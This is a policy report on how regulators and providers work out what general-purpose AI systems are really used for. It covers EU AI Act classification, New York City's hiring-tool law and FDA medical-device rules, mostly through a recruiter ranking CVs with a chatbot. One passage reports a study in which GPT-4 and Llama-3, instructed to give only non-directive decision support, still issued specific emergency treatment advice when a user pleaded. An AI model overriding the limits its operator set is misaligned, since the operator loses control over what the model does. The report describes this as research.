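# Determining what a general-purpose AI system is actually being used for

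## Label, purpose, function and capability

A general-purpose AI system is an AI system that can serve many purposes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the familiar kind. The term also covers coding agents, which write and run software on a person's instructions, and programming interfaces, through which one company's software sends requests to another company's model. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the category in nearly the same way, as any AI system that is built on a general-purpose model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes".

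Most of the AI that regulators dealt with before ChatGPT did one job. A bank, for example, trained a model on past loans to score credit. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference between these task-specific systems and general-purpose ones to how they are trained. Developers of a task-specific system start with a task and examples of correct answers. Developers of a general-purpose language model train it to fill in missing words across huge amounts of text, and the customer chooses the job later, by writing instructions or training the model a little further. The product's name therefore tells an outsider almost nothing about the job. One customer may use a subscription to draft letters, another may use the same subscription to rank job applicants, and a third may use it to build a surveillance tool.

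Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses it under its own authority, such as an employer or a ministry. The definition excludes private use, so someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem is not a deployer. The user is whoever types the request or reads the answer, often an employee of the deployer. Other companies are often involved too. A software firm may build a model into a product for recruiters, which makes the firm a provider as well (the Act calls it a "downstream provider"), and a cloud company may resell access to a model it did not train.

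Suppose an employer has 200 CVs for one vacancy. A recruiter pastes them into a general chatbot and asks for short summaries "with the strongest first". Staff call this "organising notes". The chatbot orders the summaries, and the recruiter starts reading from the top.

Managers commonly use AI in decisions about applicants and staff. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), a career site's survey of 1,500 US hiring managers, 58% said they use AI to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier. CBS News' *AI could determine whether you get hired or fired* covers another career site's survey, of more than 1,300 managers, many of whom rely on tools like ChatGPT for decisions about staff. A third of the managers with power over other people's careers had no formal training in using AI. Career sites tend to favor striking numbers about hiring, so the exact shares deserve some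 caution.

### Five descriptions of one request

The label is what a provider, deployer or user calls the use. Here it is "organising notes", and it comes from the people whose work any rule on hiring would affect. Labels are easy to collect and to change.

In EU law, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as presented in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A recruiter's plans for the system do not change it. For a general chatbot, these documents may give very little indication of a specific purpose. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, asks what ChatGPT's intended purpose is and finds several candidates: answering questions, automating workflows, comforting somebody, "possibly all of them". Providers can also narrow the stated purpose, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *How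 AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies. A chatbot may still rank CVs just as readily when its provider has ruled out hiring.

The topic is what the words in the conversation are about, which in the example is documents and summaries of them. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* shows this kind of sorting at scale, with headings such as Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing, and includes summaries under Writing. The recruiter's request would probably fall under Writing too, along with a student's request to condense a lecture. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) sorts more finely, separating what a conversation concerns from what the user is trying to accomplish in it, and lets one conversation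 have several aims. This is of limited help with the 200 CVs, because the recruiter's aim in the chat is to get summaries in an order, and the hiring happens outside it.

In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing and privately noted why they sent each message. The reasons differed in meaning from the messages, and leading models had difficulty inferring them from the conversation. The participants were volunteers with everyday tasks and no evident motive to disguise them. It would presumably be harder to infer the reasons of someone who wanted a task to sound clerical. Even knowing a user's reasons would not establish the system's function. A recruiter may sincerely believe that she is tidying her notes while the order of candidates on her screen determines who gets an interview.

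A system's function is what its output does in the decision or action it feeds into, whatever anyone calls the use. A system whose output shows a recruiter some applicants first and others much later is ranking job applicants.

*AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists 16 activities, which it treats as functions describing how an AI system contributes to a person's task. "Content synthesis" is combining or summarising material into a coherent whole. "Recommendation" is proposing a manageable set of options to help somebody decide, and "decision making" is selecting a course of action from the alternatives. The recruiter first asks for synthesis. By adding "with the strongest first", she also asks for something close to recommendation, and if she never reads past the twentieth summary, the system has come close to making a decision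 about the other 180 people. The taxonomy deliberately leaves out the field of activity, so that findings about recommendation in medicine can carry over to finance. To apply a rule on hiring, one also needs to know that the options are people who want a job.

It is hard to decide how finely to describe a use. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) takes a language model that translates messages on a social media platform and asks whether the use case is "social media". One could equally call it "next-token prediction", which means guessing the next piece of text. The CV request can likewise be accurately described as human resources, document processing, ranking applicants or next-token prediction. Ferrario partly resolves this with a distinction from the philosophy of technology between a system's core technical operation (for ChatGPT, generating text from prompts), its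 practical uses, and the social roles it takes on, such as "virtual therapist". Here, function means what the system does at the level where its output bears on a decision about somebody. Choosing that level is a convention, but a sensible one, because it is where an applicant gains or loses something.

Capability is what a model can do when prompted well, whether or not anyone ever does so. The chatbot could already rank CVs before the recruiter thought of using it that way. Capability limits the functions a system can perform, but it is weak evidence of which ones the system performs in a given office. Some rules are still based on capability. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the EU law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

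### Who can see what

If function depends on what happens to the output, it matters who can observe how the output is used. That varies a good deal with how the employer accesses the model. The table uses OpenAI's published terms as the example for the chatbot and the programming interface, and Amazon's as the example for a reseller.

| | Consumer chatbot | Programming interface | Downloaded model |
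|---|---|---|---|
| User | Request, answer and what follows | Often only the finished product's screen | The product's screen, or everything if the user runs the model |
| Deployer | The hiring decision; the conversation only through a managed work account | The hiring decision, plus the traffic if it has logs | The hiring decision, plus the traffic if it has logs |
| Company reselling access | Usually absent | Some or all requests and answers, for a limited time | Number of downloads, or of queries if it runs the model for others |
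| Provider | The conversation, with limits on which staff may read it | By default, requests and answers for up to 30 days; under stricter settings, only alerts | Nothing directly |
| Regulator | Documents, complaints and whatever others hand over | The same | The same, plus any published download counts |

Even an employer may see only part of how its staff use an AI system. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an organisation's administrator may be able to see the prompts, uploaded files, answers and history of a managed account. The administrator ordinarily can't access a personal account. So if a recruiter pastes CVs into her own account, her employer will know whom it hired but not how the shortlist was produced.

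A provider may be able to read individual requests without being able to tell what they are for. For its consumer services, OpenAI permits a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to read conversations, for instance to investigate abuse or (unless the user opts out) to improve its models. On the programming interface, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may hold prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs under Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an addition in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI says it built this because harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. The purpose of ordinary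 hiring software can be hard to see for the same reason. A program can send each CV in a separate request, ask for a score out of ten, and sort the scores on the employer's own server, so that no single request contains a ranking.

When another company resells access to a model, the developer may have no text to examine, even though it knows the model best. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, rents out models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In both cases it keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers. Amazon does not share the stored text with the models' developers.

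Developers have even less information about how people use downloaded models. The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of models whose weights people can download and run on their own computers. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer then has no central point from which to observe use. The developer can guess from abuse of comparable systems that it or others still host, or from modified versions that people post publicly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that the companies hosting models publish periodic reports on downloads, queries or users. Such counts would show how widely a model has spread, but not whether a given user is a recruiter or a novelist.

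In all three columns, only the deployer and its staff know what they did with the answer. That is the most important fact, and conversation logs don't record it, even though they are the richest evidence a provider has. The recruiter might read all 200 summaries carefully and use the order as a starting point, or she might invite the first ten candidates and reject the rest unread. The provider's log would be identical in both cases.

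### Why the answer matters

Lawmakers need to know the function because many of them attach duties to uses. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples for the AI Act, classifies three CV tools differently, although one general chatbot can do all three jobs with the same CV. A tool that scores and ranks candidates from their CVs is "high-risk", the class of permitted uses with the heaviest duties, even if recruiters can override it. A tool that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt from that class. A tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs to a vacancy falls outside recruitment altogether. The Act bases these classifications on the provider's intended purpose, and the duties for this group of uses apply from 2 December 2027.

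Wang and colleagues think lawmakers should generally aim at uses and consequences in this way. The features that all uses of a general-purpose model share, such as its size or training compute, do not correspond to any particular harm, and rules built on them are broad and shallow. Their argument is persuasive, but a rule aimed at uses works only if somebody can establish the use. Evidence of use also matters for liability, because courts mostly limit liability to harm that a party could foresee, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of the things people will do with it. Better evidence of actual use would presumably make it harder for developers to claim that they could not have foreseen a harm.

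Evaluators need to know the function for a different reason. With a task-specific system, they know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and a second evaluator can repeat the measurement. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose systems remove these advantages, so evaluators fall back on tests of broad abilities that have only a tenuous link to any real job. An evaluator who accepted the recruiter's description would test summarising by checking each summary against its CV. The chatbot could pass that test with every sentence accurate and still place the women lower.

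*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used a test matched to the function of screening job applicants. It audited 14 mainstream models with paired résumés, a method economists developed to detect discrimination by human employers. The audit ran 24,024 paired postings per model to compare names that readers associate with different racial groups and, for 13 of the models, 48,048 more to test for gender bias. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer generations of models, and models that favoured White-sounding names also tended to favour male ones. Checking the accuracy of the models' summaries would not have revealed either result, and nobody would have run the audit without first believing that employers use these models to screen people.

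The rest of this report is about which evidence reveals function, how often that evidence misleads, and what is needed to obtain it. Errors can go in either direction. If a regulator accepts the description "organising notes", 200 applicants lose legal protections intended for them, while a classifier that treats every pasted CV as recruitment also flags the candidate who wanted help with her own. Besides money, gathering evidence can require access to what users write, which is the most direct way for a provider to learn what they do with a chatbot. OpenAI built its alert-only arrangement because many organisations could not reconcile that kind of access with their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve.

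## How the EU AI Act reads a system's purpose

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to decide whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market. No customer has used the system by then, so the main evidence is the provider's own account of it. Article 3(12) therefore defines the intended purpose by that account, including "the specific context and conditions of use".

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a chatbot only for writing advertisements, and recruiters discover that it ranks CVs well. Ranking CVs is then misuse, even if half of the customers do it, and misuse alone does not make a system high-risk.

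The fullest guide to applying these definitions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they will probably still influence enforcement. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products, to follow the Commission's approach.

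### From a description to a high-risk use

With a description of the purpose in hand, the provider compares it with Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the uses on the list count. In employment they include the recruitment and selection of people, which takes in targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission reviews it every year and can add or remove uses. (AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices reaches the high-risk class by a separate route.)

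The comparison is hard to make for a general-purpose system, whose documents may mention no particular use. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude the high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. It would do so "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Capability, which Article 3(12) does not mention, therefore helps determine which purposes an authority attributes to the provider. Hiring would easily qualify as such a use. A chatbot can rank CVs, and most of the American hiring managers in Resume Genius' survey reported screening applications with AI, so a provider could hardly call the use unforeseeable.

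Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples, presentation or product positioning promote those uses. The draft requires limits that are clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials".

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by keeping a person in charge. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose or the area in which it is used. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight exempted them from the classification.

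The draft also treats several components as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. For example, one component might extract data from CVs, another score the data and a third sort the scores. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. Hiring software that splits a ranking across separate requests would therefore still count as a ranking tool.

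### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3), which are meant to cover tasks too minor to materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Most of its examples concern visas, public benefits and school admissions, and the table applies the same reasoning to hiring.

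| Condition | Hiring task that would probably qualify | Hiring task that would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Converting CVs to text and filing them by vacancy | Ranking CVs, or marking them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different assessment |
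| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Showing a reviewer where finished shortlists depart from earlier practice | Working out criteria from old shortlists and proposing a new one |
| Preparatory task | Indexing CVs so that a recruiter can search them | Recommending which applicant to interview |

None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by merit is clearly profiling, but sorting people by age or height need not be if nobody draws a conclusion about them from it. The provider of a profiling system may not argue that its task was minor, presumably because the exceptions are meant for systems that leave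 the assessment of a person to somebody else, and a profiling system makes that assessment itself.

The rule can also apply to a system that evaluates someone other than the applicant. The Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, a task that could fall under the exception for detecting deviations. But the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, which is profiling, so the exception does not apply.

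Article 6(3) is the step in the test that comes closest to assessing function, because it depends on the role the system's output plays in a decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker's commentary, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, likewise finds a "functional test" in the recruitment guidance, based on whether the AI meaningfully shapes access to roles. But the function that counts is still the one the provider intends.

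The provider also decides for itself whether an exception applies. It records why the exception applies and why the system does no profiling, and it registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can request this assessment, evaluate the system themselves, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules. If the exception is valid, the high-risk duties do not apply to the provider or the deployer, so an employer that buys such a tool relies on the provider's assessment.

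### Three providers and the same 200 CVs

Suppose that three companies sell equally capable chatbots, and that the recruiter with 200 CVs could be making her request to any of them.

A provider may advertise its chatbot as an assistant for every kind of work and never mention hiring, and an employer may then use it to rank applicants. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot is high-risk, because the general description covers recruitment and nothing excludes it. Article 6(3) doesn't exempt it, because ranking applicants is profiling. The provider must draw up technical documentation, run a quality management system and show that the chatbot meets the Act's requirements. The employer has the separate duties of a deployer.

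The provider with a bare disclaimer excludes employment decisions in one sentence of its terms of service, while its website shows a manager sorting job applications. An authority following the draft would disregard the sentence and reach the same result as for the silent provider. The result is less clear when a disclaimer accompanies marketing that is merely vague. Such marketing does not promote use in hiring, but the materials as a whole do not consistently limit that use either. Under the draft's wording, the disclaimer probably fails here too, though the provider would have a respectable argument.

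The provider with coherent limits has terms that exclude screening and ranking applicants, repeats the exclusion in its instructions and sales material, and uses no hiring examples. Recruitment therefore does not make its chatbot high-risk. The chatbot would still rank the 200 CVs exactly as the other two would, because this part of the test does not require the provider to make it refuse.

In that case the provider's duties may pass to the employer. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer that sets up a permanent screening process on the chatbot has fairly clearly changed its purpose. It is much less certain whether one recruiter does so by pasting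 in CVs on a single occasion. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

An employer in this position may also get no help from the company that made the chatbot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists what an original provider must give a company that takes over its role: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The obligation does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that sets coherent limits therefore keeps its chatbot out of the high-risk class and does not have to help a customer who ignores them. The employer would have to vouch for a model that it did not build and may be unable to inspect, and few employers are likely to realise that they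 have taken on this role.

### Objections to the broad reading

The Commission could still soften paragraph 12. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide to the rules, reports that the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and committed to adopting a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so any changes from the May draft are unknown.

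The European Union postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before a cut-off date get a further grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. The grace period probably helps chatbots less than other products, because providers update chatbots often.

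Companies that sell general chatbots have good reason to resist paragraph 12, and the Act's wording gives them some arguments. Article 3(12) refers to the use that a provider specifies, so a company that has never mentioned hiring can argue that it did not specify that use. It can also object that the draft counts "reasonably foreseeable" uses as part of the purpose, while the Act applies those words to misuse, which by definition lies outside the purpose. Article 25 also mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect every chatbot to start out as high-risk.

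The best reply is that a company advertising an assistant for any task is also advertising it for hiring. The companies' reading would let a provider reduce its duties by describing its product more vaguely. The mention in Article 25 is also consistent with the Commission's view, because a general-purpose system with coherent limits stays outside the high-risk class until a customer changes its purpose. The Commission seems to have the better argument about the Act's aim, though the companies have a decent argument based on its literal text. The Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

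Another objection is that a chatbot that counts as high-risk for every listed use would have to satisfy the Act's requirements for marking exams, scoring credit, examining asylum applications and selecting staff, all at once. Its provider sees little of what happens in any of these settings. Lawmakers conceded in the Digital Omnibus that complying with the Act had been more burdensome than they expected.

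But a provider can avoid most of this burden by writing clear limits into its documents, giving up little except some marketing. The exclusions that Bertuzzi found in some providers' policies would have to become more thorough, and many providers will probably make that change and keep selling the same product. The rule is therefore less onerous than companies might fear, but it also protects applicants less than it first appears to.

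The test's deeper weakness is that authorities apply it by examining documents, not how recruiters use the system. A chatbot that thousands of recruiters use to rank people can therefore stay out of the high-risk class. The Commission also states that a system can be high-risk even if nobody uses it. Evidence of actual use could still matter in borderline cases, for instance by showing that a use was foreseeable or that a company's sales staff encouraged it, but the test does not require providers to collect that evidence.

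Divided supervision makes the gap harder to close. When the same company or corporate group develops both a chatbot and the model it runs on, the European Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive power to supervise the chatbot's provider. National authorities remain responsible for outside deployers such as the employer. So the officials who review the usage policy will often work for a different authority from those who can ask the recruiter what she did with the ranking.

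### The ban on nudification systems

The Act's new ban on "nudification" systems works differently. These systems make realistic nude or sexual images of real people, usually from ordinary photographs. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations.

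The new text of Article 5 covers systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. The test for the ban can be a system's purpose, its ability or its missing safeguards, depending on who is involved and what they have done.

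A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material. Whatever the provider's intent, it also breaks the rule if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse that people observe or report. The ability to produce the material is not enough to break the rule, and the European Union says providers may continue developing the underlying technical capabilities. This test uses ability much more specifically than the Act's training-compute threshold for general-purpose models does.

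Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on their purpose. Someone who uses an ordinary image generator to undress a colleague in a photograph breaks it, even if they had to get around the provider's good safeguards. Using a poorly protected generator to make lawful pictures does not break the ban, nor does producing a prohibited image by accident.

A provider may not sell a general image generator in the EU if users can reliably make nudified images with simple requests and the system lacks adequate safeguards, even if the provider sincerely forbids nudification in every document it publishes. Coherent limits were enough to keep a CV-ranking chatbot out of the high-risk class, but here they are only one possible safeguard, alongside training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent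 the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Which safeguards are reasonable also depends on how the provider distributes the system, for example as an open-source release.

An authority can investigate much of this without knowing what any customer meant to do. It could submit photographs of consenting volunteers with a range of requests and count how often the generator complies. A similar test of a chatbot would show only that it can rank CVs, which is harmless until somebody uses the ranking to choose among applicants. Testing has a limit with images too, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. The European Union therefore expects systems intended for intimate images to include a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent.

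The ban also bears on the dispute over paragraph 12, because it lists the intended purpose and the foreseeable outcome as separate grounds. A chatbot company can argue that lawmakers would hardly have needed the second ground if a system's purpose already included its foreseeable uses. This argument has some force but is not conclusive, because the second ground also covers a provider that clearly excluded the use but failed to prevent it.

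In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compilation of comments from member states, Ireland supported a simpler ban on systems that "enable" this material but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Such a ban could have covered most capable image generators. The conditions on foreseeability and safeguards avoid that, but some of their terms are vague. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that the Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

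A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. These sites generally advertise what they do, so authorities will probably find it harder to reach their operators than to establish their purpose.

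## Labels that understate what a system does

Employers, health companies and chatbot providers, unlike the operators of nudification sites, often have a reason to play down what their software does, since a milder description can bring lighter duties. American lawmakers have tried a different test in each of three fields: hiring, medical advice and companionship. New York City's test for hiring tools is how much weight an employer gives to the tool's output. The test in federal medical device law is what the maker intends, and in California's law on companion chatbots it is largely what the chatbot can do.

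### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

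The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the department's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies only on its score or ranking, gives that result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by people or supported by other evidence.

Suppose the recruiter with 200 CVs works in New York, and her employer's policy gives equal weight to years of experience and the order in which the chatbot lists applicants. The employer can then say that the law does not apply, because the order doesn't outweigh every other criterion, even though it determines half of the result. The recruiter may also not follow the policy. If she never reached an applicant's summary, the employer considered only the order for that applicant, but nobody could prove this without knowing where she stopped reading.

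Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that two employers could use identical models and have different duties, because each describes its own decision process. An applicant could meet the same vendor's tool twice and have the protection of an audit only once. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool is exempt. (The European Commission's position that human involvement does not change a system's purpose would rule out much of this argument.)

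About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the first six months.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, although they look terrible. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may have decided that its tool is exempt, sent its notices by email, or commissioned an audit and not published it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can't establish that it did not.

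The audits that employers did publish are probably unrepresentative too. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. By an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, and nearly all the published audits had ratios above that. An employer with a worse result has good reason to withhold it, because publishing it could help applicants bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the fines. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

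In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Both figures are for possible violations, and one company could account for several, so the true violation rate is still unknown. But a clean review by the city was evidently weak evidence that a company complied with the law.

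The city also relied heavily on complaints. Another compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city received two complaints in two years and correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. Routing every call correctly would probably not have brought in many more complaints, because applicants seldom know that software ranked them. In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Employers that consider their tools exempt will usually do neither.

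The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More inspections should catch employers who ignored the law. They will be less effective against employers who say the ranking was only one factor, unless inspectors also examine how those employers chose whom to interview.

### Medical advice in the United States

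In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges that intent from objective evidence, meaning what the maker visibly says and does with the product, and doesn't have to accept the maker's own description. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), an industry group's summary, lists labelling, instructions, marketing and sales demonstrations as such evidence. If a company labels its software "for information only" while its sales staff show hospitals how it picks a drug, the demonstration is evidence against the label. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that a product's functionality can also count, so the FDA can consider somewhat more evidence than the documents central to the EU's test.

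Makers can still gain a lot from careful wording, because most or all device rules don't apply to two kinds of product. The FDA revised its guidance on both kinds in January 2026.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products whose makers intend them only to encourage a healthy life. An app that claims to "manage stress" qualifies, but one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder does not. An app that tracks sleep and exercise is also allowed to claim that this tracking, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". All three apps could run the same code. The FDA says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices, so a maker that chooses the right words may never have its app examined.

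The FDA withholds wellness status, however, if the labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality includes, for example, treatment guidance or alerts that recommend a specific clinical action. A "sleep coach" that tells people to change their medication would fail this test however the company advertises it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the other exemption, for software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

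- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published studies.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

The condition about recommendations leaves the most room for a mild label, because advice on a screen looks much the same whether a doctor weighs it or just follows it. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA has removed this language. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One of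 its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) nevertheless says the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since the FDA kept many of its existing policies.

This exemption covers only tools for professionals. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may apply other lenient policies to it.

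Providers of general chatbots mostly need neither exemption, because they state that their products are not for medical advice and the FDA therefore does not regulate them as devices. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the British regulator, the MHRA, similarly considered general-purpose models unlikely to qualify as devices if their developers make no medical claims. Meanwhile, the public increasingly uses chatbots for health decisions, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

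*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general model within the decision-support exemption, using 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The prompt described the model as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office that lacked FDA authorisation, so it could support a professional's judgement but never replace or direct it. The prompt also warned against giving directives in time-critical cases.

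The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care for an imaginary patient. Next they described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They also repeated everything with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the prompt. The table shows how often the models gave device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

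| Request | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The zeros for preventive care refer to final answers. Without the examples, Llama-3 started giving device-like advice in four preventive care responses and then replaced it with a refusal.

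All of the advice was clinically appropriate. Some of it suited only trained staff, such as giving intravenous antibiotics for sepsis, while some was ordinary first aid, such as giving naloxone for an overdose. A model that had obeyed its instructions and withheld the naloxone advice would have been less useful, so the experiment is not evidence that the models were dangerous. But it is good evidence that a provider or hospital cannot determine a model's function just by stating it in the instructions. The instruction was in effect a label, and the models gave more weight to the emergency.

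The percentages are out of date. Weissman and colleagues tested only two models, both now several generations old, and other prompts might have worked better. The FDA has since changed its guidance, and National Law Review reports that the condition about recommendations no longer mentions time-critical decisions. But the FDA still holds that a professional with an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, so software for such decisions would fail the last condition.

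A regulator could repeat this experiment on any chatbot without reading customers' conversations. The legal difficulty would remain, because the results show what the system does when somebody asks, while the statute refers to what the maker intends. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should treat language models that provide therapy-like functions as medical devices.

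### Companion chatbots in California

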